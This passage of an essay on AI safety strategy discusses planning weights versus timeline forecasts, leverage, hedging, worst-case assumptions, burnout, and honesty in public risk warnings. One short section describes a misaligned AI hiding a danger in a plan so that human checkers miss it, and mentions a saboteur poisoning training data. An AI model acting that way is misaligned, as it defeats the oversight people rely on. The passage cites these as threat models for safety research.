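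Passing the test doesn't make a credence accurate, since a person can be consistently wrong. The test also assumes that she trusts her future judgment. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane. That gives her no reason to raise her estimate before she boards. Likewise, if a researcher expects a new job in AI safety to double her p(doom) just because her colleagues will all be worried, she should keep her current estimate and distrust the higher one later.

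## Does planning for an early arrival of powerful AI distort the choice of research?

People can plan for AI to arrive early without expecting it to. In the first example of a planning weight, a researcher gave early arrival a 10% chance but still had reason to prepare for it, because a year's work would do twelve times as much good if AI did arrive early. Many people in AI safety choose topics, jobs and degrees this way. This can go wrong if they later mistake the weight for a forecast, or if they treat an early date as a deadline without multiplying its probability by the good their work would do.

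### A master's degree, with and without leverage

The newsletter Multiplier gives the example of someone who could take a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, she can work seven years without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the rate with it. Both amount to seven years of work at her original rate, so she has no reason to prefer either.

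The newsletter recommends asking when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, and giving each of several periods a share of the answer. Its figures come from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who roughly endorsed them in a conversation. It then multiplies each period's share by leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Planning weight |
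|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each one by that total gives the weights in the last column.

She misses the period before 2029 while she studies, then is 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. If she counts only the share of decisions, she loses 15 and gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, so the degree is just worth taking. If she also counts leverage, she loses 45 and still gains only 18, so the degree would have to double her effectiveness to break even.

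Greenblatt thinks work on early scenarios has more leverage for two main reasons. Few people are working on the problem now, whereas governments and many others will probably have joined in if AI takes longer. The work is also easier to aim, because we have a good idea which companies, methods and politicians would be involved if powerful AI arrived in the next two years.

The figures of 3 and 1/3 are much shakier than those reasons. Multiplier's writer adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving in 2024, and admits that they may be totally wrong. The 1/3 has no effect on this decision, since the degree makes no difference after 2036. The 3 could be a good deal lower without changing the answer, because any leverage above 1.2 for the years before 2029 counts against the degree. But nobody can estimate leverage well enough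 to tell 1.1 from 1.3, so people who think early scenarios have only slightly more leverage should not let this calculation decide for them. (The writer is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back.)

### Quoting the weight as a forecast

The 44% measures how much attention this person should give the years before 2029, given what she could do in them, not the chance that powerful AI arrives by then. Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028.

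If the researcher tells a minister that there is a 44% chance of powerful AI before 2029, he may pay for a measure that is worth its cost only when the chance is at least 30%, and so isn't worth it at 25%. The minister also has different powers from hers, and so different leverage. He needs the probability to work out his own planning weights, and he can't recover it from her 44% unless she tells him that she multiplied by 3.

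The error can grow as people pass the number on. A colleague who takes the 44% for a probability may apply the same leverage again when he plans his own work, which raises the weight on the years before 2029 to 73%. If someone else repeats the mistake with his figure, the weight reaches 90%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

### Leverage for researchers and for donors

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that people who favour early scenarios have left something out. Preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future it makes possible, so the benefit of the work is

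reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without a takeover.

They compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To estimate the value of the future in each, they assume that nearly all of it depends on avoiding four kinds of failure. The table gives Taylor's estimates. Each probability assumes that there is no AI takeover and that the failures in the rows above haven't happened.

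| Probability that | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| War, pandemics and similar catastrophes: avoided | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The early scenario loses value mainly because a sudden jump in AI's abilities would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The late scenario loses value mainly because China is more likely to be in the lead, and Taylor and MacAskill think extreme concentration of power is more likely there. (The note gives 0.14 for 2045, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16.)

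On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. If someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario to have higher leverage there. On MacAskill's estimates, the ratio is 1.54. A threefold advantage in reducing risk in the 2027 scenario would easily exceed both ratios, but a small advantage wouldn't.

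Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers who can start now probably meet these thresholds, but that donors probably don't. If AI research becomes automated by the end of 2027, there is too little time to train people or build organisations, so it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well. Donors could also have more money later. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. If progress is slower in the later scenarios, donors may also be able to hire AI systems to do safety research. For work on other problems, such as preventing coups by people who control AI, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided an AI takeover in that scenario.

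A researcher and a donor can therefore hold the same credences and plan for different years. Suppose both give early arrival a 30% chance and late arrival a 70% chance. The researcher would do three times as much good if arrival is early, and the donor would do twice as much good if it is late. Multiplying each probability by the relative good they could do gives the researcher 0.9 for early arrival and 0.7 for late, and the donor 0.3 and 1.4. Early arrival therefore gets 56% of her total weight and 18% of his. If they quoted these percentages as probabilities, they would seem to disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, although they differ only in how much good they can do in each scenario.

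The four-row calculation is weak evidence by itself. Taylor and MacAskill had expected longer timelines to do best, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured the early scenario. Their more lasting point is that nobody has a single leverage figure that applies to all problems and resources.

### Hedging or betting?

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution over AI timelines, because well-informed experts have disagreed about them for so long. Even Kokotajlo's distribution is broad. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

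Planning for such a wide range is hard because the later scenarios look unlike the present. If powerful AI arrives in 2035, today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt and been replaced, and researchers may be using different methods. American limits on chip exports, which could help if powerful AI arrives soon, will have given China years to build its own chip industry. So research tailored to today's models, or a political strategy built around the people now in office, might be useless by then.

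Ord wants governments and academics to hedge more against an early arrival of powerful AI, by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he worries about people who already work on AI risk. He suspects that they have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date, though he isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the field's whole portfolio.

The difference between a hedge and a bet matters more for a field than for a single person. One person may do best to put all her effort into the scenario with the highest planning weight. If everyone does the same, the best projects for that scenario soon have enough staff, and the next person adds little. In a simple model of this, the benefit from each period is its planning weight times the logarithm of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort then matches the planning weights. On Multiplier's figures, 44%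 of the field would work on the years before 2029 and 56% on the years after. That would be a large hedge, since only 15% of the important decisions fall before 2029, but it would become a bet if 90% of the field worked on those years.

Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should focus on early arrival anyway. He thinks that work aimed at an early date has more leverage and remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date tends to transfer less well if AI comes early. He is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the field's work should go into improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late.

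How much transfer does his argument need? Take a 25% chance of early arrival, and projects that do 10 units of good if AI arrives when they assumed it would. A project aimed at late arrival does 1 unit if AI comes early. A project aimed at early arrival keeps a share t of its value if AI comes late. The expected benefits are

early project: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 10t = 2.5 + 7.5t

late project: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75

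so the early project is better only if it keeps more than 70% of its value. But if all work does three times as much good when AI comes early, the first terms triple, and the early project needs to keep only a little over 10%. Someone who accepts Multiplier's leverage hardly needs the claim about transfer, while someone who thinks leverage is about equal needs a great deal of it. Nobody seems to have measured how much transfer there is.

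The early project could also do harm if AI comes late. One critic of Greenblatt's reply notes that AI companies can argue that powerful AI is coming soon, so responsible people should be at the front of the race to build it. If powerful AI turns out not to be coming soon, the companies will still have sped up the race. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small, at least for the safety work he has in mind. Another reader thinks Ord has the balance wrong, because a lot of research on AI problems other than alignment rests on an unstated assumption that there will be plenty of time to use the results.

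### The work that takes too long

The projects most likely to lose out are those that take several years to become useful. Ord's list of such projects includes doctorates, books, new research fields, organisations, foundational research and a slow rise through a government department. Some such projects have grown large. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant when Allan Dafoe told him about it ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work on it.

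Ord once decided against writing another book because he thought AI was too close. He now thinks he overrated that argument. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that direct work may be worth more now than later because so few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the chance of AI arriving before slower work has an effect. Even so, he guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

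People who treat their median forecast for AGI as a deadline give a project no credit for anything it would achieve after that date. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models, has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and then spend months looking for something faster and worse. A supporter of research into raising human intelligence says funders have told him several times that AGI will come too soon for it to matter. They could be right, but if the research needs 20 years, it matters a lot whether they give AGI a 90% or a 40% chance of coming first.

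Newcomers may be especially prone to this. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes people who enter the field, come to believe in short timelines and a high p(doom), and immediately drop everything for work that is useful only if AI comes early. Many of them lack the experience to contribute much by then. The post recommends writing down a credence for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the best plan for each year, and how much each plan would reduce p(doom), then choosing the plan with the highest product of credence and impact. This keeps the credence separate from the estimate of impact. It would be better if people also wrote down what each plan would achieve if AGI arrived in either of the other two years, since a doctorate begun for the sake of 2042 might be quite useful in 2032.

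The most debated choice is whether to do a PhD. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* claims that early-career researchers undervalue doctorates, and mentions that people in the field were often surprised that its author was doing one. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises readers to think harder about whether they suit a particular programme than about the median forecast for powerful AI. Someone who would be three times as productive in one job as in another can ignore a fair amount of uncertainty about leverage.

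Most of the evidence about what the field as a whole is doing consists of impressions. *Multiplier* suggests that the field's actual split is probably not far from the leverage-weighted one, which would mean that Ord's worry is misplaced. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, says only that it would be interesting to analyse how much effort goes towards each timeline.

A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the field provides a benchmark. Their median answers gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. If work aimed at the years up to 2030 has three times the leverage of work aimed at later years, the two periods get equal planning weight (3 × 25% against 75%). A field that shared these views and put much more than half its effort into the years up to 2030 would need some further justification. When asked which areas should get more resources, respondents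 who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Beliefs about dates therefore go together with different priorities, but the survey didn't measure how much of respondents' current work depended on an early date.

Staff numbers are weak evidence of how far early deadlines have shaped the field. A 2025 count found about 620 people working on technical AI safety, only 8 of them at groups it listed under "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what it is for something to have goals and pursue them. An early deadline would discourage slow theoretical work like this, but many people gave it up for other reasons, and the count missed some university researchers.

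### Assuming the worst

Researchers also plan for scenarios they think unlikely when they assume the worst case. In 2021, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tried to separate the reasons people give for doing this. Some are reasons to predict a bad outcome, and others are reasons to prepare for one. He thought that his colleagues often confused these reasons, and he had confused two of them himself until the day before he wrote about it.

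When someone is trying to beat you, it makes sense to predict the worst case. If a misaligned AI proposes a plan and ten people check it for hidden dangers, the AI will look for a danger they will miss. It doesn't help much that only a tiny fraction of possible plans contain one. Training is different because it isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If half the models it could produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half, and a researcher who assumes the worst will be too pessimistic.

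Researchers can work from a worst-case assumption without believing it. Cryptographers design a code as if an enemy read every message, although they know that usually nobody is reading. A code that survives this assumption will also work in easier conditions. Similarly, some AI safety researchers design training methods as if they had no tools for inspecting the inside of a model, though they expect to have some.

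The method has a drawback unrelated to calibration. Another researcher objected that most worst-case assumptions in machine learning make a problem impossible, and that he expected methods built on realistic assumptions to generalize quite far. Someone who insists on the worst case may spend years on an unsolvable problem and reject a partial solution that would have been good enough.

Shlegeris also discusses a reason for working on bad scenarios that depends on leverage. Progress on safety may do little if disaster is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and most if the outcome is in the balance. He assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve. If P is the probability of disaster, the effect of a little extra progress is then proportional to

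P(1 − P),

which is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. The same work does about 25 times as much good in a world where P is 50% as in one where P is 1%.

Someone whose overall p(doom) is 10% should therefore often work on scenarios worse than they expect, and someone at 90% should often work on scenarios better than they expect. Both might end up on the same project, so an outsider can't infer their credences from their research. Delaney finds a similar pattern in arrival dates. People with a low p(doom) may think that most disasters would follow an unusually early arrival, and should plan for that. People with a very high p(doom) may think humanity survives only if AI comes late. He thinks the reasons for acting on early dates are a bit stronger overall, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline. He calls this very simplistic,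 though, and wants people in different jobs to specialise in different dates.

The curve is only a guess, and if everyone works on the scenarios where P is 50%, the neglected ones become more attractive. A simpler reason to prepare for unlikely failures is that there can be many of them. Shlegeris mentions a terrorist who joins the staff labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. If there were 100 such dangers, each with an independent probability of 0.5%, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A researcher who spends a year on one of these dangers doesn't necessarily think it is likely.

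### Assumptions that make planning easier

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in the field, thinks that planning inside unlikely scenarios usually ends badly. In a post about how to "die with dignity", published on 1 April 2022, he imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world. The scheme almost certainly won't work, but if it fails everyone will die anyway, so the person decides to act as if it will work. This can sound reasonable in terms of expected value, because only the futures where the scheme works are worth anything.

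Yudkowsky objects that people don't stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome possibility, they reason that it would doom them if true, so they may as well assume it's false. Four independent assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being right have less than a 1% chance of all being right. He says people who reason this way rarely keep count of their assumptions. He also expects that survival, if it happens, will depend on a piece of luck that nobody planned for, and that the people best placed to use it will be those who kept track of what was really going on.

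His argument doesn't count against planning weights themselves. A planning weight includes the scenario's probability, so it shrinks whenever someone adds a condition to the scenario. People who assume the scenario is true have in effect set that probability to 100%, so adding conditions no longer lowers the weight. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, prefers the attitude of a losing card player who keeps watching for the few cards that could still win the game. He concedes that this may encourage people to assume "comfortable improbabilities", though he tells them not to.

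Assuming that powerful AI will arrive early can be convenient for a researcher choosing a project. Early scenarios seem easier to plan for partly because people fill in the details from the present. For example, she might plan for AI that arrives before 2029 (25%), comes from one of today's leading companies (say 80%, given early arrival) and uses methods like today's (say 70%, given both). This combined scenario has a probability of 14%, so if she gives it the full 25%, she overstates its planning weight by nearly four-fifths.

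### Living as if there were an emergency

A belief in early arrival can also change how hard people work. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) describes meeting people who put parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. She proposes asking how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it. Skipping sleep may be right for someone with a five-hour deadline, but someone with a year to work should probably sleep normally.

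A researcher who gives up exercise, friends and days off might get 40% more done for 18 months and then be unable to work for a year. At 18 months she has done 25.2 months' worth of ordinary work, which puts her 7.2 months ahead of a colleague who kept a steady pace. At 30 months she is 4.8 months behind him. If the crucial moment has a 25% chance of coming at 18 months and otherwise comes at 30, her expected gain is 0.25 × 7.2 = 1.8 months and her expected loss is 0.75 × 4.8 = 3.6 months, so overworking isn't worth it. If work does three times as much good in the early scenario, the weighted gain rises to 5.4, which is more than the loss and makes overworking the better choice.

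A person who believes she has high leverage could use this arithmetic to justify wearing herself out. Salamon's second question matters more here, because the calculation assumes that the extra hours go into something useful. Salamon thinks our "maps" of how to make AI safe are poor, and that many people exhausting themselves on one path might contribute as much within five years by building general abilities. If nobody knows which project will help, people benefit from being rested enough to notice that their current one won't. Salamon would not have been surprised if the period of highest risk came either within a couple of years or more than thirty years later.

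Emergencies can also be appealing in themselves. One reader of Salamon's essay realised that he was drawn to situations in which every move is forced, because they spare him from weighing up options. That appeal could bias someone towards expecting powerful AI early more than fear would. A researcher with thirty years to plan for has to choose between a doctorate, a company and a family, but most of those choices disappear if there are only two years.

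Salamon reports seeing more burnout than she thinks is useful, including among people working themselves to exhaustion in fairly random machine-learning internships. Many people have told her that they lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of AI safety or effective altruism. Her account is based on people she had met and heard from, so we can't tell from it how common this is. She also sees people burning themselves out over many other kinds of supposed emergencies, which suggests that beliefs about AI are not the only cause.

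Others in the same circles describe different experiences. One LessWrong user says burnout was a big reason they decided to take things more calmly, and that people should save their hardest work for when the end looks closer. Another works 50 to 70 hours a week and says he would work about as hard if his timelines were five years shorter or fifteen years longer. To find out whether expecting AI early wears people out, someone would have to follow researchers in similar jobs with different timelines and record their hours, their health and whether they leave the field.

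## Do public warnings about AI say more than the researchers believe?

A researcher can keep her forecasts separate from her plans and still mislead the public, who hear only what she chooses to tell them. Some critics think people in AI safety exaggerate the danger to frighten the public into acting. Others accuse the same people of hiding how worried they are so that politicians will take them seriously.

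### What makes a lie noble

The idea of a noble lie comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates designs an ideal city. He proposes telling its citizens that they grew inside the earth, and that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates knows this is false, but he hopes it will make people care more for the city and for one another. He would like even the rulers to believe it.

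A speaker therefore tells a noble lie only if she disbelieves what she says and says it for her listeners' good. Critics of the official 2020 advice on masks accuse health officials of telling one. A researcher who knowingly exaggerates to win a grant is telling an ordinary lie, but she isn't lying if she believes the exaggeration. The table shows four ways a minister could get the wrong idea from a researcher.

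| | Her credence in a disaster | What she tells the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Noble lie | 5% | "50%", because she thinks he would ignore 5% |
| Sincere error | 50%, though her evidence supports 5% | "50%" |
| Selective emphasis | 5% | How the disaster would unfold, with no probability |
| Silence | 50% | Nothing, because he asked about something else |

Someone who hears only a researcher's public warnings can't tell whether she is exaggerating for a good cause or is sincerely mistaken. Better evidence of exaggeration would be a private message with a lower estimate of the risk, different figures for different audiences in the same month, or a refusal to bet at the odds she states in public. A motive to exaggerate isn't enough, because honest people have such motives too.

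People also disagree about whether selective emphasis is dishonest. The business school Chicago Booth reports that the researchers Huppert and Levine define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which can include dodging a question. University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026) summarises a different account by the philosophers Nick Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard, in which acting honestly means following the rules that others have entrusted you to follow. If so, an official adviser might be obliged to tell the minister her probability estimate, even if a campaigner has no such obligation to the audience at a rally.

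### The charge of exaggeration

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called short AI timelines a scam. She had been talking to a colleague about an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying they would help people build it sooner. The colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

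Taylor argued that predicting early dates attracts money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Fear of rivals also attracts money. In the 1980s, American companies and the Defense Department started their own projects in response to a Japanese AI programme, which then missed many of its goals. Taylor also thought that the field punished its critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked AI research in 1965, his colleagues in the field were afraid to be seen having lunch with him.

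Taylor used the word "scam" but did not think that most of these people were consciously lying. She blamed motivated reasoning that they hid from themselves, which would make most of their claims sincere errors. One reader objected that it was unfair to use words like "scam" for honest reports of biased thinking, and added that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. Nonprofits need donors, so his second point only partly answers her. To show insincerity, Taylor would have needed evidence that the organisation's leaders privately expected AGI much later, or that the secret reasons did not exist. She offered neither, and described her evidence as suggestive. The 20 years run until 2039, so nobody can yet say that the organisation was wrong. In the February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, the median date by which respondents gave AGI an even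 chance of arriving was 2033, but Taylor could reply that these people face the same incentives.

Other critics see hype and panic about AI as parts of the same sales pitch. New Lines Magazine published *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* in 2023, soon after a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk called for a halt to AI development. The article notes that Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, two prominent believers in an AI apocalypse, were also skilled at selling grand visions of technology. A cynic could say that their warnings kept them in the news, but the article acknowledges that they might believe what they say. Their sincerity would be in doubt if they had told investors the danger was small, but the article gives no evidence that they did.

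Announcing that a product might kill everyone is also an odd way to advertise it. Thomas Edison staged public electrocutions of animals in the 1880s and 1890s to make people afraid of alternating current, which his competitor was selling.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, meaning that it was scaring people into passing rules that would hurt smaller rivals. To prove this, he would have to show both that the rules favour Anthropic and that its leaders think the risk is lower than they say, because a company can profit from rules against a danger it sincerely believes in, as makers of fire doors do. His post gave no evidence about the leaders' private beliefs.

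In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues look at researchers' conduct instead of their motives. They ask why researchers who really think AI could plausibly cause extinction don't want to stop all AI research or outlaw the chips it runs on. They suspect that most researchers would reject such measures, and conclude that "at some level" these researchers recognise that extinction is unlikely.

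People's actions are good evidence of their beliefs only if we know how high a risk they would need to see before acting. Suppose a researcher thinks that a halt would do 2% as much harm as the disaster and would have a one-in-five chance of preventing it. She should support the halt only if she puts the risk of disaster above 2%/0.2 = 10%. If she puts it at 5%, she can oppose the halt and still sincerely warn about extinction. Opposition is stronger evidence of insincerity when someone claims the risk is 50% and opposes every burdensome precaution. This argument does not apply to people who call for a halt.

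Some advocates openly discuss using forecasts and frightening events to persuade people. The head of PauseAI US wrote in *Enough about AI timelines* that a good timeline estimate can be worth making partly as "a tool for outreach", and gave *AI 2027* as her example. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* looks forward to the next public scare, because the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 had made some sceptics take the danger more seriously. But it also tells readers not to fear-monger or overstate their certainty. Using a sincere forecast to persuade people is not a lie, though the year in *AI 2027*'s title was earlier than its main authors' median forecasts.

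None of these critics has cited a researcher's private estimate that is lower than the public one. Others can also exaggerate what a researcher said, as the coverage of Christiano's Toronto lecture did.

### The charge of cowardice

Christiano had faced the opposite complaint three years earlier. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabe accused him of "the loudest silence" in AI safety. Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, wanted AGI development to stop. He and Gabe had met many people who privately agreed but thought a halt was politically impossible. These people argued for milder measures and avoided sounding extreme so that politicians would keep listening, and they felt honest because they never said anything false. Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something untrue.

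Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", under which a company promises to add safeguards or pause when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. Christiano's organisation had called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe complained that AI companies could then present a halt as a fringe position, although many people in AI safety thought a saner world would already have stopped.

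Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He wrote that he had often said the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult. Another commenter thought the essay attributed views to people who did not hold them, and gave his own rough estimates.

| What happens | His p(doom) |
|---|---|
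| His overall estimate | 35% |
| A US executive order in 2024 pauses the training of larger models | 25% |
| A good US regulator enforces safety rules passed in 2024 | 5% |
| Countries jointly halt all AI progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

These figures partly reflect the kind of world that would adopt each policy, since a world able to agree on a ten-year halt would probably be handling AI well in other ways. Still, someone with these beliefs could sincerely prefer the regulator to a simple pause. He compared it to campaigning for fewer nuclear weapons without mentioning that world peace would be better. But he agreed that people and organisations, especially AI companies, should state their views on the risk clearly.

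A third commenter, who had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating grants, thought many of them were leaving out what worried them most. These people argued for regulation by warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They believed that warning, but the commenter thought most of them were more afraid of an AI takeover and expected officials to find that harder to take seriously. The commenter would call this lying only if someone asked these people directly about takeover and they implied a lower risk than they believed.

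This is one person's impression, but it comes from conversations with the people concerned, and the critics who allege exaggeration have no comparable evidence. Leahy and Gabe also describe private conversations, including some with company leaders who supposedly think progress should stop. They don't name or quote these leaders, so readers can't compare the leaders' private and public statements.

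Some readers replied that a lie of omission is not a lie. The follow-up post *On Lies and Liars* describes one reader's argument that witnesses would not need to swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth if leaving things out were already lying. That may be right about the word "lie", but courts ask for the whole truth because an incomplete answer can mislead a jury just as badly as a lie. A researcher who advises a parliament on AI risk is in much the same position as a witness. If she discusses only biological weapons, the members may pass a law that does nothing about the danger she fears most.

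### How climate scientists handled the same pressures

The climatologist Stephen Schneider described this conflict in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. As a scientist, he said, he had to include every doubt and caveat. As a person who wanted to prevent a disaster, he needed media coverage, and that meant "scary scenarios" and simple, dramatic statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, adding "I hope that means being both."

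Opponents often quoted the passage without its last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied that he had been complaining about short interviews, not recommending exaggeration. He proposed using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing them up with articles and books that included the caveats. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

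His critics assumed that this pressure would make scientists exaggerate. In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, compared past projections with what had happened since and found more underestimates than overestimates. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3. In its first report, however, the panel had predicted too much warming and too much sea-level rise.

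Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Because scientists value restraint, they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and they fear a false alarm more than a missed danger. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the figures in its report. His account suggests that the report understated what scientists believed. The charge that AI researchers exaggerate lacks this kind of insider evidence of a gap between belief and publication.

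Their best example of the pressure comes from ozone research. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a large hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA staff of creating a panic for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

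Not everyone accepts the theory of least drama. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) interprets the examples as a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The IPCC's 2007 forecast of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 fits this interpretation. The panel left out any future acceleration in ice flow from the polar ice sheets because its models could not predict it. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg disputes the stronger claim that scientists completely underestimated climate change. He considers their projections broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

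Either explanation could apply to AI. A panel that includes only the dangers it can measure will report a model's scores on hacking tests and leave out the chance of an AI takeover. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups writing a joint assessment understate dangers more than individuals do. If so, an official report on AI risk may be milder than its authors' private views, while a forum post by one of them may not be.

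### Do precautions frighten people?

A precaution may also lead the public to overestimate a danger, even if nobody has exaggerated it. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this for electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. They gave 246 people, mostly young, a short text saying that an international commission considered the current limits safe. Three-quarters of the texts also mentioned a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools and hospitals. Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

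People who had read about a precaution felt more threatened, and it made little difference which precaution it was. In some of the texts, the researchers added a sentence explaining that scientists were unsure whether the limits were strict enough. This sentence had no significant effect, although this uncertainty is the usual reason for taking the precautions.

In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to let residents help decide where to put masts. It did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but they trusted the authorities' health protection less.

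Later studies found a smaller and less reliable effect. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea that precautions raise perceived risk in an experiment in nine countries and found only partial support for it. The experiment found no support for the hope that precautions reassure people. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2020) combined the experiments up to 2017 and found that information about precautions raised perceived risk by about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read about a precaution felt more at risk than about 56% of those who did not.

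Some of the larger studies found even less of an effect. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) did not find the original effect among 1,717 Australians. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) tested advice such as keeping calls short on 1,448 people in Germany and Greece. Germans who read the advice rated phones as more dangerous for someone who takes no precautions (3.56 out of 7, against 3.21 among those who did not read it). The Greeks showed no significant difference, and trust did not fall in either country.

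Feeling threatened is also different from expecting harm. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018) sat 137 people in front of a fake wireless router. Those who had read precautionary advice reported no more symptoms than the others.

It can be reasonable to treat a precaution as evidence of danger. Suppose a reader gives phone masts a 10% chance of being harmful. She thinks that the authorities would certainly take precautions if they knew of a harm, and would take them half the time if there were none. When she hears about the precautions, she should raise her estimate to

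0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 18%.

If she thinks the authorities would take the same precautions either way, her estimate should stay at 10%. AI companies that announced new safeguards in 2025 left their readers with the same problem. A company can help by explaining what it has found and how low a risk would have been enough for it to act. The Australian experiment included a message explaining that the advice was for people who wanted to reduce their exposure, rather than a response to a proven risk. The message made no difference, but the ordinary advice had not raised perceived risk either, so there was little to correct.

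### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

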